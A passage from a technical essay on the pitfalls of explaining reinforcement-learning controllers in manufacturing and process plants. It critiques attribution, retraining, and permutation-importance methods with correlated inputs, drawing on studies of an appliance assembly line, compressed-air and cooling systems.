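Randomisation also cannot remove a correlation that comes from a formula. Suppose orders and stock vary independently, and net demand is orders minus stock. Net demand then has a correlation of −0.71 with stock if orders and stock have the same standard deviation, and −0.32 if the standard deviation of orders is three times as large. How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to learn. Caraker and colleagues calculate how many interventions it takes to tell which of two variables has the larger effect when changing one still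 moves the other. The number grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the remaining correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 requires 100 times as many interventions as a correlation of zero.

If the policy uses all three quantities as inputs, an engineer can add any multiple of (net demand − gross demand + stock) to its score without changing any action, because the formula makes that expression zero in every possible state. The eight flags on the Miele line are also tied together, since exactly one of them equals 1 after the first lot. Adding 2 to the weight of every flag in a linear score and subtracting 2 from the constant term therefore doesn't change the policy's actions, but it raises the Input x Gradient attribution of the active flag by 2. However varied the orders are, they cannot determine which version training will produce.

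A trainer could go further and overwrite single inputs at random, so that the readings contradict each other. The policy would then learn to handle mismatched readings, which may be useful if sensors fail. But the plant's behaviour doesn't determine the right response to such states, so the trainer has to decide which reading the policy should rely on. Training with any kind of randomisation also produces a new policy, so it provides no information about the one already running.

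### Retraining without a variable

Removing demand from the inputs and retraining shows whether the remaining variables can replace demand. It doesn't show whether the original policy used demand, because the test doesn't examine that policy. With d = −b, performance would not drop, because the new policy can use −b instead. Removing the buffer instead would not reduce performance either, because the new policy can use d. These results would be the same whether the original policy used the buffer, demand or both.

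The test would be misleading in the driving example. The original network relied on the dashboard light for every decision to brake, yet training without the dashboard improved the driving. It would be wrong to conclude from unchanged or improved performance that the original network had ignored the light.

When the correlation is imperfect, the loss from dropping a variable depends on the data as much as on the variable. If the correct score is −b and the new policy uses only demand, the best linear substitute leaves an error variance of 1 − r², where r is the correlation. The error variance is about 0.10 at r = −0.95, so the buffer would look nearly dispensable under steady orders, but it rises to 0.75 at r = −0.5, so the buffer would look essential under erratic ones.

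A drop in performance is more informative. If several policies retrained without the buffer all do clearly worse, and poor training is not the cause, then the remaining inputs are not enough to match the original performance, so the original policy must have used information from the buffer. A single retrained policy is weak evidence, because performance can change with the random seed alone.

The procedure is useful for deciding how to build the next policy, for instance whether a plant can do without a sensor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method that gives the policy only the variables that matter causally, so that it is unaffected when the others turn into noise. This requires knowing beforehand which variables those are. Removing one of two redundant inputs also settles which of them the new policy relies on, but Caraker and colleagues note that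 the result is a different model, which may have lost useful information. On the Miele line, a policy trained without the demand figures could respond to demand only as far as buffer duration reflects it, and the planners would have to test its schedules from scratch.

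## What explained production and process controllers have shown

Researchers who explain industrial policies tend to check whether the attribution scores make sense to an engineer. But when the buffer is low and demand is high, a scheduler could reasonably rely on either variable, so the scores can seem sensible whichever one the policy uses. Fischer and colleagues published enough numbers from the household appliance line to calculate how well their scores separate buffer level from demand.

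### 103 decisions on the appliance line

Fischer and colleagues took a policy already trained on six simulated weeks with different demand and buffer sizes. They ran it on synthetic orders designed to resemble real ones and recorded the state and action at 103 decisions. The policy made product 5 more than 65 times and product 8 only 13 times. By their description, it changed product six times, and its last run of product 5 was 33 lots long. A rule that always repeated the previous product would therefore have matched 96 of the 102 choices after the first.

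The explanation software could not read the original network, so the researchers rebuilt it in another programming library and copied the weights. The copy chose a different product from the original in 5 of the 103 decisions. Identical weights should give identical outputs for the same input, so the mismatches must have had another cause, perhaps the action mask, which lies outside the network, or random action selection in the original. Fischer and colleagues treat the mismatches as noise and do not report which decisions they affected. If several occurred at the six changes of product, the copy would be a poor guide to the decisions that most need explaining.

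The researchers then applied DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient to the score of each of the eight actions. Before computing any attributions, they wrote down two hypotheses about what these should look like:

- *Criticality*: high net demand for a product, a short buffer duration, or both should favour making it.
- *Setup effort*: having just made a product should favour making it again.

Both hypotheses have exceptions. If another product is more critical, the policy should switch to it, and the flag and the demand for the current product may then count against making that product again. If no product is critical, the policy may continue making a product whose buffer is already full.

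The researchers based their hypotheses on the reward, knowledge of the line, and an exploration of the same 103 decisions, which covered how often the policy made each product, in which order, and with what average buffer and demand. They wrote the hypotheses after seeing these data but before seeing the scores, so agreement between the hypotheses and the scores is less surprising.

DeepSHAP matched both hypotheses for products 1, 5 and 8. Product 7, which the policy made least often, had too few cases to show more than part of the expected pattern. Input x Gradient matched both hypotheses for products 1 and 5, but for products 7 and 8 it supported only the criticality hypothesis, and weakly.

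### The missing demand figure

The table shows the Input x Gradient scores of each product's own variables for the action of making that product. A dash means the variable was not among the ten with the largest scores. The last two columns give the average demand figures in the dataset.

| Product | Buffer duration | Flag for last product | 24-hour demand | End-of-period demand | Average 24-hour demand | Average end-of-period demand |
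|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.08 | – | – | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.10 | – | 0.08 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 7 | −0.04 | – | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.014 | 0.331 |
| 8 | −0.18 | – | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.042 | 0.857 |

For product 5, buffer duration has the largest score of all 33 inputs, and end-of-period demand has the fourth largest. The product's own 24-hour demand is not in the top ten, although the reward penalizes criticality, which is that demand divided by the buffer duration. These scores have at least four possible interpretations. One, which an engineer might reach, is that the policy responds to stock and the weekly plan but not to the next day's demand.

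One possible explanation is that a correlated input carries the same information. The buffer duration of product 5 is usually short when its 24-hour demand is high, so a network could learn to avoid critical states from the duration alone. The score for making product 5 would then hardly respond to the 24-hour demand. But while the correlation held, the policy would still behave as if it tracked that demand.

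Another possibility is that the network responds strongly to 24-hour demand for product 5, but this demand is usually small. Input x Gradient multiplies each slope by the input's value, and the product's average 24-hour demand is only about 6 per cent of its average end-of-period demand. The tenth-largest score in the list has a size of 0.02. If the network reads both inputs on the scale of the published averages, the slopes can be roughly estimated by dividing average scores by average inputs. By this estimate, the slope for 24-hour demand could be almost four times the slope for end-of-period demand without the variable reaching the top ten. When the buffer covers the next day's demand, net demand is zero, so its score is zero however steep the slope is.

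A variable's effects in different states could also cancel out, because the published list has one score per variable for the whole dataset. If demand for product 5 favours the product in some states and counts against it in others, the average can be close to zero. Fischer and colleagues' hypotheses allow for such reversals when another product is more critical.

Product 8's 24-hour demand is even smaller on average, yet it has a score of 0.05 for making product 8 and −0.05 for making product 5, so small values alone don't keep a demand figure out of the top ten. On the same rough estimate, product 5's average slope for its own 24-hour demand is at most about a third of product 8's.

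Product 5's 24-hour demand also ranks tenth among the scores for making product 8, at −0.012. A nonzero score requires a nonzero slope, so the network responds to this figure in at least some states. The figure lowers the preference for product 8, which favors product 5, but the score doesn't show whether this ever changes a decision. Choosing between the remaining explanations would require the slopes at individual decisions and a test in which the policy receives a different demand figure.

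DeepSHAP does not settle the question either. In describing its results for product 5, Fischer and colleagues name ten variables, but these include neither of the product's own demand figures, even though end-of-period demand ranked fourth under Input x Gradient. The results may differ because Input x Gradient uses zero as its reference point, while DeepSHAP uses a background sample.

### Hypotheses that fit either variable

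Fischer and colleagues propose hypothesis matching as a general procedure for industrial policies, in which engineers compare attribution scores with their hypotheses about the policy's behaviour. If the scores agree with the hypotheses, the engineers can present the hypotheses to planners as an interpretation of that behaviour. If they agree only in part, the engineers check the data and domain knowledge, revise the hypotheses and retest them, preferably on new data. If the scores and hypotheses still disagree, the engineers question the attribution method or the policy itself. The procedure is meant to make explanations falsifiable, so that engineers don't accept one just because its plot looks convincing.

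Agreement does rule out some faults. A policy that made more of a product as its buffer filled, without saving setup effort, would fail the check. A policy whose demand inputs reached the network in the wrong order might also fail. Finding such mistakes is useful to an engineer about to install a scheduler.

However, the check can't show whether the policy relies on buffer duration, demand or both, because any of these would fit the criticality hypothesis. In each case, the policy would favour products with short buffer durations or high demand. An attribution split of 90 to 10 between the two variables would fit the hypothesis as well as a split of 10 to 90.

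The log has the same ambiguity. Fischer and colleagues report the values around a switch from product 5 to product 8. Product 5 had no net demand for the next 24 hours and a buffer duration of 0.522. Product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and a buffer duration of 0.174, so its criticality was 1.098. With these values, a policy would choose product 8 whether it compared demand, buffer duration or criticality.

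The exceptions weaken the test further because the two hypotheses can predict opposite signs. The setup hypothesis explains a positive score for the last product's flag, while the criticality hypothesis can explain a negative score by a shortage of some other product. A full buffer should count against making a product, unless the policy is continuing a run to avoid a setup. These exceptions are reasonable descriptions of good scheduling. One could test them by separating the decisions in which another product was critical from those in which none was, but with only six changes of product in the data, the test would have little evidence.

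Fischer and colleagues' readings of end-of-period demand show how flexibly attributions can be interpreted. In the DeepSHAP results for product 5, high end-of-period demand for product 1 counts against making product 5, which they take as support for the criticality hypothesis. In the results for product 8, however, the same demand favours making product 8. They respond that criticality depends mainly on 24-hour demand and that product 8 may have been more urgent. Both readings could be right, but they treat the variable as less relevant only when its sign doesn't fit the hypothesis.

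In one case the check missed a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues write that full buffers of products 8, 1 and 6 supported making product 5. The Input x Gradient scores for these buffers are 0.12, 0.07 and −0.06, so the score for product 6 has the wrong sign. Product 6 had no demand in the dataset and its buffer was mostly full, so its criticality was always zero. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason for its buffer to matter.

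Fischer and colleagues defend their interpretation by arguing that it agrees with domain knowledge and by checking it on a second week, taken from real production. In that week, the policy made product 4 in 37 decisions and product 5 in 30, and the rebuilt network disagreed with the original twice. DeepSHAP again matched the hypotheses for product 5. The pattern for product 4 was unclear, but a fuller buffer seemed to push the policy towards making more of it, contrary to the criticality hypothesis. They explain this by setup effort, because 36 of the 37 lots came in one uninterrupted run and most demand figures were close to zero.

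Input x Gradient did not support the hypotheses in the second week. Its largest score for making product 4 was about four billionths, although the policy chose product 4 more often than not. The researchers attribute the contradictory results to the data containing only two actions. Another likely reason is that the network gave one action a probability close to 1 in nearly every decision. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the inputs, so if the researchers explained action probabilities, the scores would be tiny and would explain little about why the policy favored one action so strongly.

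The second week provides some evidence that the DeepSHAP pattern for product 5 was not specific to one set of orders. It can't show which variable produced the pattern, because the same formulas still linked the buffer to net demand. A week with high demand and full buffers, or low demand and short durations, would have been more useful because the competing explanations would have predicted different choices.

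Fischer and colleagues prefer DeepSHAP to Input x Gradient partly because it matched the hypotheses more often. This assumes that the hypotheses describe how the policy works, which is what the scores were supposed to test. A method that always assigned high scores to plausible variables would do well by this standard even if the network used different ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the policy's logic, and that their methods cannot provide evidence of causal effects. Their conclusion that both methods "are well-suited to explain the behavior of the agent" therefore goes further than their evidence.

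### A compressed-air policy with inputs changed on purpose

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, also fed a policy inputs they chose. Their policy controls one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. They also trained a version for a single compressor. The policy's inputs are the system pressure, the current load of each compressor and a forecast of air consumption. The forecast covers one, three or five steps of five seconds each, depending on the version. On one representative day, the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

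The effects of pressure and demand are hard to separate here, as are those of buffer and demand on the assembly line. Pressure falls when the factory draws more air than the compressors supply, so low pressure will often accompany high demand. A log of normal operation may not show which of them makes the compressors speed up.

| Method | States | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
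| Input sweep | forecast varied from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, at five fixed pressures | the forecast figure changes the output at a given pressure | how the policy responds when real consumption rises |
| Average size of the gradient | 800 random states | how sensitive the policy is to small changes in each input | the direction of the response, and the effect of large changes |
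| SHAP | 120 random states, compared with 1,024 others | how far each input moves total output from its average | how the policy divides the load between compressors |
| SHAP over time | one sequence that varies demand and one that varies pressure, other inputs fixed | how the scores change as one input changes | behaviour when the plant responds to the policy |

The input sweep gives the clearest evidence. At the lower pressures, the compressors' output rose with the forecast in every version of the policy. It rose smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three, as the policy brought in another machine. Pressure stayed fixed while the forecast changed, so a correlation between them can't explain the response. The forecast therefore has input influence, at least in the states that Bezold and colleagues tried.

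Some of those states are outside normal operation. The test pressures were 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 bar, and the policy kept the pressure below the system's limit of 8 bar on the day of the evaluation. The researchers chose extreme inputs to see whether the policy would behave sensibly there. The tests are useful for that, but curves at 8.2 bar provide little information about an ordinary shift.

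Bezold and colleagues also do not specify whether they changed all the forecast steps together or only one when they used three or five steps. Forecasts five seconds apart will usually be similar, so changing one alone would create an unusual state. The researchers do not report what the network's memory unit held when they fed in isolated states, either. Because this unit lets earlier inputs affect the current output, the same pressure and forecast might produce a different output in continuous operation.

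Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure first in every version of the trained policy. Bezold and colleagues sampled states at random instead of taking them from a log, so the plant's usual link between pressure and demand probably had little effect on these scores. However, the plant may rarely or never reach some of the sampled states. The researchers do not report correlations between the inputs, either in the random states or in the two weeks of factory data they collected.

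For the single-compressor version, the gradients suggest that the policy responds almost entirely to pressure and very little to the forecast. Yet the sweep showed a steady response to the forecast in this version too. Both results may be right, because a small gradient can add up to a large change over a sweep that goes to three times the compressor's capacity. The ranking by gradient also depends on scaling. In a three-compressor version, normalised pressure spans about 0.6 units, while the normalised forecast goes up to about 1. An engineer who had only the gradients might wrongly conclude that a faulty forecast would do no harm.

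The methods disagreed about the version with three compressors and three forecast steps. SHAP gave the load of compressor 1 a larger average score than the first forecast value, but the gradient method ranked that forecast value above all the compressor loads. They disagreed possibly because the policy spread its response over three similar forecast values, so each scored low. Adding up the forecast scores at each decision would show whether the forecast as a whole still outranked the load of compressor 1.

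SHAP's low scores for compressor loads elsewhere should also be read with caution, because the researchers explained the sum of all the policy's outputs. If a high load on compressor 1 makes the policy shift work to compressor 2, one output falls and the other rises, and the two changes cancel in the sum. The low scores are evidence that compressor loads have little effect on total output, but they don't show that the policy makes little use of them.

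Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training. The load of compressor 1 ranked highest, above pressure and forecast. They call this an incorrect identification and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a policy has learned plausible control. However, a badly trained network may respond most to that compressor's load, and the score would then correctly describe a bad policy. Detecting such policies is one of the main reasons to compute attributions. Treating implausible scores as errors and plausible ones as confirmation makes it harder to discover that a policy relies on the wrong input.

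None of these tests measured plant influence. When a machine starts to draw more air, the forecast rises, and the pressure falls a little later if the compressors do not keep up. The policy responds to both changes by increasing output. The sweep measures only the response to the forecast, so it may understate how strongly the policy reacts to a real rise in demand over several decisions. The SHAP sequences also leave out the fall in pressure, because the researchers fixed the other inputs instead of letting the plant respond.

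### Weather and water temperature in a cooling system

A policy can respond to a physical quantity mainly through other variables. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) studied a policy for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. Every two minutes, the policy switches pumps, cooling towers and chillers on or off and sets two valves. In simulation, it reduced energy costs relative to conventional rules by 29 per cent in the training year and 15.7 per cent in another year.

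The policy takes 36 variables as input: 18 water and equipment temperatures, 15 machine operating states and tank levels, and the outdoor temperature, humidity and electricity price. Stobert and colleagues used KernelSHAP to explain all 13 actions over one hot September day, with a background sample from a full year of simulated operation. They conclude that the internal temperatures dominate the decisions and that weather and electricity price have only a minor influence.

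Cooler weather can change the policy's decisions even if the policy gives almost no weight to the two weather readings. Cooling towers release heat to the outside air, so temperature and humidity affect how cold the returning water gets, and the policy reads the water temperatures directly. This fits Stobert and colleagues' description of the policy as avoiding the chillers whenever thermal conditions are favourable. An engineer could take the weather readings' low scores as a sign that a faulty weather sensor would do little harm on a day like the one they studied, but it would be a mistake to infer that the policy would run the chillers just as often in a cool week.

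The electricity price is different because it affects the water temperatures only through the policy's actions. Within a single decision, a change in price can reach the policy only through the price input, so its input influence and plant influence are the same. A low score for price is therefore better evidence that price matters little, although one September day may not include the price changes that would matter most.

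Using a full year as background also makes KernelSHAP query unvisited states, which can combine the air temperature of a September afternoon with water temperatures from a January night. In their procedure, Stobert and colleagues run the policy, compare its behaviour with the conventional rules and compute SHAP values. They do not measure correlations between the inputs or change one input to check conclusions drawn from the scores.

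Other researchers try to replace the network's logic with rules planners can read. Kuhnle, May and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable reinforcement learning in production control of job shop manufacturing system*, combine the accuracy of neural networks with the readability of decision trees and demonstrate the approach in a simulation of a real semiconductor factory. A readable rule is easier to discuss than a list of 33 scores, but a tree can still split on the wrong one of two correlated variables, as with SILVER.

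It is hard to tell from the wider literature how common such correlations are. In *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control*, Mayerhoff and Schmidt reviewed 196 studies published between 2018 and 2024. They left out a detailed analysis of state variables because the studies reported them too inconsistently. Without a list of a policy's inputs, a reader can't judge which of them are likely to move together. The review also found that most studies tested their policies in synthetic simulations and that none reported sustained autonomous control of a live production system. Most of these researchers could therefore have changed stock or orders in their simulation and watched the policy respond.

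### How a split score can mislead a planner

Fischer and colleagues want to give planners the confirmed hypotheses instead of dozens of plots, so that a planner would read that the policy makes a product when its buffer is low or its demand is high. Neither they nor Bezold and colleagues tested how planners or operators understand such explanations. Fischer and colleagues call for human studies that measure effectiveness, satisfaction and trust. They also cite a survey by Milani and colleagues, which found that researchers rarely assess whether people understand explanations of learned policies, although visualisations are popular.

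Fischer and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that people prefer explanations that fit their view of the world, which gives some reason to expect planners to misread attributions. A planner already believes that a good scheduler should consider both stock and demand. A score divided between the two will look right, so the planner has little reason to ask whether the policy uses both.

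The linear policy described earlier uses only the buffer, but in one state its conditional Shapley values are 0.87 for the buffer and 0.63 for demand. Suppose a planner sees that demand accounts for 42 per cent of the policy's score of 1.5. A customer then places a large order of product 5 for Friday, which is not yet in the schedule. To build up stock in time, the planner raises the demand figure by hand from 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. The score does not change, because the policy does not use demand. It would rise by about 0.45 if the 0.63 measured how strongly the policy responds to demand.

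The score stays at 1.5 because the policy gives demand a weight of zero. Pre-assembly makes no extra units, and on Friday a final assembly station may stand idle waiting for product 5. The planner would have done better to order an extra lot directly. Marginal Shapley values of 1.5 and 0 would have shown the planner not to rely on the demand figure. Entering the higher figure in a test copy of the policy would have shown the same thing, because the score would not have changed.

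## Testing a trained policy by setting its inputs

An engineer who can query a copy of the policy can set each input separately, for example by changing only the demand figure. A log of past decisions can't replace this small experiment. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of hospital studies, where researchers can't manipulate the variables independently and so have to compare patients who were equally ill.

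### One input over its range

For the Miele policy, the engineer might keep 32 of the 33 inputs fixed in one state, set the buffer duration of product 5 to twenty values between the lowest and highest in the log, and record the probability of every product at each value. This gives a response curve for that state. The engineer would repeat the test on a few hundred states, which should include the rare decisions at which the policy switched products.

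Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use the standard names. The curve for a single state is an individual conditional expectation curve, and the average over N states is a partial dependence function:

PD(x) = (1/N) × [ f(state 1 with the input set to x) + … + f(state N with the input set to x) ]

A policy with memory needs the same history before each query. The engineer must also scale changed values the same way as real ones. Bezold and colleagues, for instance, normalise the demand forecast before their compressor policy reads it. If the policy gives one product a probability close to 1 throughout, the engineer should plot the scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities.

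Averaging can cancel out opposite effects in different states, as it can with attributions, so the engineer should also look at the individual curves.

Many points on a curve will combine a buffer duration with a demand that rarely occurs with it. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each curve where the changed value is plausible given the other inputs, but they warn against averaging only these parts. For example, suppose a policy uses only the buffer and makes product 5 with probability 0.9 when the buffer is low and 0.1 when it is high. Every curve for demand is then flat. High demand is plausible only in the low-buffer states, and low demand only in the high-buffer states, so the average of the plausible parts climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as demand rises, although the policy does not use demand.

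Accumulated local effects, a method that Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced in 2020, avoids this error by taking differences before averaging. At each level of demand, it selects the logged states with roughly that demand, raises demand slightly in each and averages the changes in output. Adding up these averages from the lowest level upwards gives the curve. If every individual curve is flat, all the changes are zero and the method shows no effect of demand. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) turns the method into an importance score. The small steps keep the queries close to logged states, but they can miss a threshold that lies far from all of those states.

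### Two inputs at two levels

To separate the effect of the buffer from that of demand, the engineer can query the policy at all four combinations of low and high buffer and demand. The table gives invented probabilities of making product 5 for four policies. In the log, low buffers nearly always occur with high demand and high buffers with low demand, so the combinations in the last two columns are unusual.

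| Policy | Low buffer, high demand | High buffer, low demand | Low buffer, low demand | High buffer, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relies mostly on the buffer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| relies mostly on demand | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| needs both a low buffer and high demand | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| needs only one of them | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the policy in the top row, the effects are:

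- lowering the buffer at high demand: 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70
- lowering the buffer at low demand: 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
- raising demand at a low buffer: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10
- raising demand at a high buffer: 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

The interaction is the difference between the buffer's effects at high and low demand. Here it is zero, so the buffer contributes 0.70 and demand contributes 0.10, each regardless of the other's value.

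The two common combinations alone give a difference of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. This is the sum of both effects, and these two numbers are not enough to separate them, since all four policies produce the same 0.80.

The test also distinguishes between two policies that can have the same attributions. One makes product 5 only when the buffer is low and demand is high, while the other needs only one of those conditions. When both conditions hold, marginal Shapley values computed from the two common states are 0.20 for the buffer and 0.20 for demand under either policy. The interaction is +0.80 for the first policy and −0.80 for the second. If a faulty data link reported low demand during a real shortage, the first policy would stop making product 5 and the second would continue.

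A result from one state may depend on the other 31 inputs, so the engineer should repeat the test over many states and report the spread. On the Miele line, changing only the 24-hour demand leaves the end-of-week demand unchanged, so a small response could mean that the policy uses the end-of-week figure instead. Changing both together measures their joint influence. To separate their effects, the engineer can test two values each of the buffer and the two demand figures, in all eight combinations.

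### Rare states and impossible ones

One objection to this test is that the unusual combinations may never occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that testing the importance of pregnancy this way can require predictions for pregnant men. Kumar and colleagues call changing some of a case's inputs before querying the model "inherently misleading", because the model may have learned little about the altered case. But a combination missing from the log may just be rare, in which case the test shows something the scheduler could one day do.

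In the running example for product 5, setting the buffer and net demand to 100 each requires only that gross demand fall from 300 to 200, and setting them to 200 each requires it to rise to 400. An engineer can therefore work out which orders a test state implies and compare them with the plant's order history.

Other combinations are impossible by definition, whatever the orders. If a product has two days of stock, that stock covers the next 24 hours of demand, so its 24-hour net demand can't also be high. But a product with 20 hours of stock can have a high 24-hour net demand if final assembly has scheduled a large run for the last four hours. Setting the "high" stock level at 20 hours instead of two days therefore makes the test state valid, though rare.

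The flow balance adds constraints on what can follow what. Suppose the flag marks product 5 as the last type made, so a lot of 50 has just entered the buffer. A stock of 10 units is then possible only if final assembly withdrew at least 40 units while pre-assembly was making the lot. Process equipment has similar limits. In Bezold and colleagues' simulation, the tank pressure follows a mass balance:

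next pressure = pressure × (1 + net volume change / tank volume)

In a hypothetical tank where the net change in one time step is at most 1 per cent of its volume, a pressure of 8 bar can move by no more than 0.08 bar. A test that raises the pressure input from 7.9 to 8.3 bar between two steps puts a history in the policy's memory that the tank can't produce.

A state can satisfy every constraint and still be far from anything in training. Checking each input separately won't reveal this, because a buffer and a demand that are both within their usual ranges may never occur together. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For standardised buffer b and demand d with correlation r, the distance from the average state is

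√[ (b² − 2r·b·d + d²) / (1 − r²) ]

At r = −0.9, the familiar state with b = −1.5 and d = 1.4 has a distance of 1.5. Changing demand to −1.4 raises the distance to 6.5, although neither value is unusual on its own. If the two variables are jointly Gaussian, 99 per cent of states lie within a distance of about 3.0. This formula suits continuous inputs, so the engineer would compare a state with flags only with logged states that have the same flags. The comparison should include states from both training and operation, since a simulator with varied orders may have covered combinations the plant has not yet reached.

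The engineer also has to decide whether to recalculate inputs that are derived from other inputs. Lowering only the buffer duration of product 5 leaves a fill level that no longer matches the stocks. Recalculating the fill level fixes the mismatch, but the policy's response then reflects changes in both inputs. Recalculating net demand as well would make this a test of plant influence. To keep net demand fixed in a consistent state, the engineer can lower the stock and the orders by the same amount and recalculate everything else. Comparing the policy's response to this change with its response to the change in duration alone shows whether the mismatch affects the result.

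An experiment by Hooker and Mentch helps show how to interpret a policy's output at an unvisited state. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points. The target was one input plus noise, and a second input had a correlation of 0.9 with the first but no effect on the target. Near the training data, the forests' predictions did not depend on the second input, but far from the data they did. When neural networks were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions differed more from one network to another as the queries moved farther from the training data.

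Those distant predictions are poor estimates of the target, but they are still the forest's actual outputs. Testing a scheduler means testing the trained function itself, so Kumar and colleagues' objection is too strong when the question is how inputs influence its actions. The scheduler's response to a rare state shows what it would do there, but not that the action would be good, because training never rewarded or penalized it. A retrained scheduler might also respond differently. The response to an impossible state is relevant only to faults that corrupt some of the inputs.

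### Shuffling an input freely or among similar states

Response curves need a separate set of queries for each value. A cheaper summary, permutation importance, shuffles one column of the log, so that each state gets its buffer figure from another state, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, define it as

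importance = E[ loss(Y, output after shuffling) ] − E[ loss(Y, original output) ]

where Y is the correct answer. A scheduler's log has no correct answers, but the engineer can use the policy's own original output as Y. The second term is then zero, and the importance measures how far shuffling moves the output.

Free permutation shuffles an input's values among all states, while conditional permutation shuffles them only among states with similar values of the other inputs. For the policy in the top row of the table, suppose that each common combination makes up 45 per cent of the log and each unusual one 5 per cent. Freely shuffling the buffer changes the probability of product 5 by 0.35 on average, and freely shuffling demand changes it by 0.05. Conditional shuffling gives most states the value they already had, so the average change falls to about 0.13 for the buffer and about 0.02 for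 demand. If the log had no unusual states, conditional shuffling would change nothing and both inputs would score zero.

The two procedures test different null hypotheses, which Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, set out:

- *Free permutation*: the input is independent of the outcome and also of all the other inputs.
- *Conditional permutation*: the input is independent of the outcome once the other inputs are known.

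Buffer and demand are correlated, so the free hypothesis is false for them before anyone queries the policy, and we learn little about the outcome by rejecting it. Free permutation is more useful for measuring a fixed function. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, cite a proof that a version of the measure based on squared changes in output is zero if and only if the function does not depend on the input, so this version can be used to test for input influence.

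Conditional permutation can give a score of zero to an input that the policy uses. Suppose a controller reads two identical pressure sensors and responds to the difference between them. In normal operation, the difference is always zero and each reading determines the other, so conditional shuffling has no effect. Free shuffling gives both sensors a large score, which is correct for the controller because a fault in either sensor would change its action. Ewald and colleagues use the same function, one input minus its exact copy, to warn that free shuffling can give a positive score to an input unrelated to the outcome. That warning matters to a scientist studying the outcome rather than the controller. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that two redundant inputs both get a conditional score of zero regardless of their coefficients.

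For a linear policy with two standardised inputs, Hooker and Mentch's results give an input with weight w a score of 2w² when it is permuted freely and 2w²(1 − r²) when it is permuted conditionally on the other input, where r is the correlation between the two. If the policy uses only the buffer, with a weight of −1, and r = −0.9, the buffer's score drops from 2 to 0.38. Demand scores zero under both methods. Unlike conditional Shapley values, conditional permutation gives no credit to an unused input, but it understates the importance of the used one.

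Free scores can be far above the conditional ones even when extrapolation has not inflated them. In the linear example the gap is large, although the policy responds to the buffer in exactly the same way near the data and far from it. *TRIP* (2025), a test for distorted importance scores, treats such a gap as a sign of inflation from extrapolation.

Extrapolation inflates scores in more flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten inputs, two of them correlated at 0.9, and trained models on 2,000 cases. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three independent inputs with the same true coefficient, and often above another input whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly.

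Researchers disagree about whether extrapolating beyond the data is worse than understating a variable's importance. Borgonovo and colleagues call free permutation flawed and propose ways to keep the shuffled points near the data. One method converts each input to a normal scale by rank, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts back. They judge a method by whether it finds the variables that matter in the process that generated the data. Zhu and Apley consider understated importance just as harmful as extrapolation, especially if someone later breaks the correlation by controlling the inputs separately. For measuring how much each input influences the policy, free permutation with feasibility checks is the better starting point, because conditional scores fall as the correlation rises even when the policy stays the same.

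An engineer can also preserve only some of the dependencies. Ewald and colleagues describe relative feature importance, which shuffles an input among states that agree on a chosen set of other inputs. On the Miele line, the engineer could shuffle the buffer duration of product 5 among states with the same last product and a similar fill level, but across all levels of demand. This breaks the correlation under investigation and avoids many of the contradictory states. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes a related approach by Molnar and colleagues that divides the data into groups and shuffles within each group. This approach works only if the data can be split into suitable groups.

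### The smallest change that alters the action

A planner may prefer to hear what would have made the scheduler choose differently. A counterfactual state is the state closest to the actual one in which the policy takes another action. Saulières notes that explanations of this kind are under-represented in research on reinforcement learning. To find one, a program searches for the state x′ that minimises

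distance(x, x′), subject to the policy choosing a different action at x′

The input changes needed to switch products differ among the four policies in the table. Suppose the buffer is low, demand is high, and each policy makes another product once the probability of product 5 falls below 0.5. For the policy that relies mostly on the buffer, raising the buffer is enough to switch products, but lowering demand is not. For the policy that needs both conditions, either change is enough, so "the buffer would have had to be higher" and "demand would have had to be lower" are both valid explanations. For the policy that needs only one condition, both inputs must change.

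Correlation between inputs affects which change counts as smallest. For example, a policy might start a lot of product 5 when the buffer b is below −1, without using demand d. In the state with b = −1.5 and d = 1.4, the smallest change by ordinary distance that prevents the start raises b to −1 and leaves d unchanged. Someone who wants a realistic counterfactual might use the Mahalanobis distance instead. With r = −0.9, raising b alone has a length of 1.15, but raising b by 0.5 and lowering d by 0.45 has a length of only 0.50. The search would choose the combined change, and a planner could wrongly conclude that demand affected the decision.

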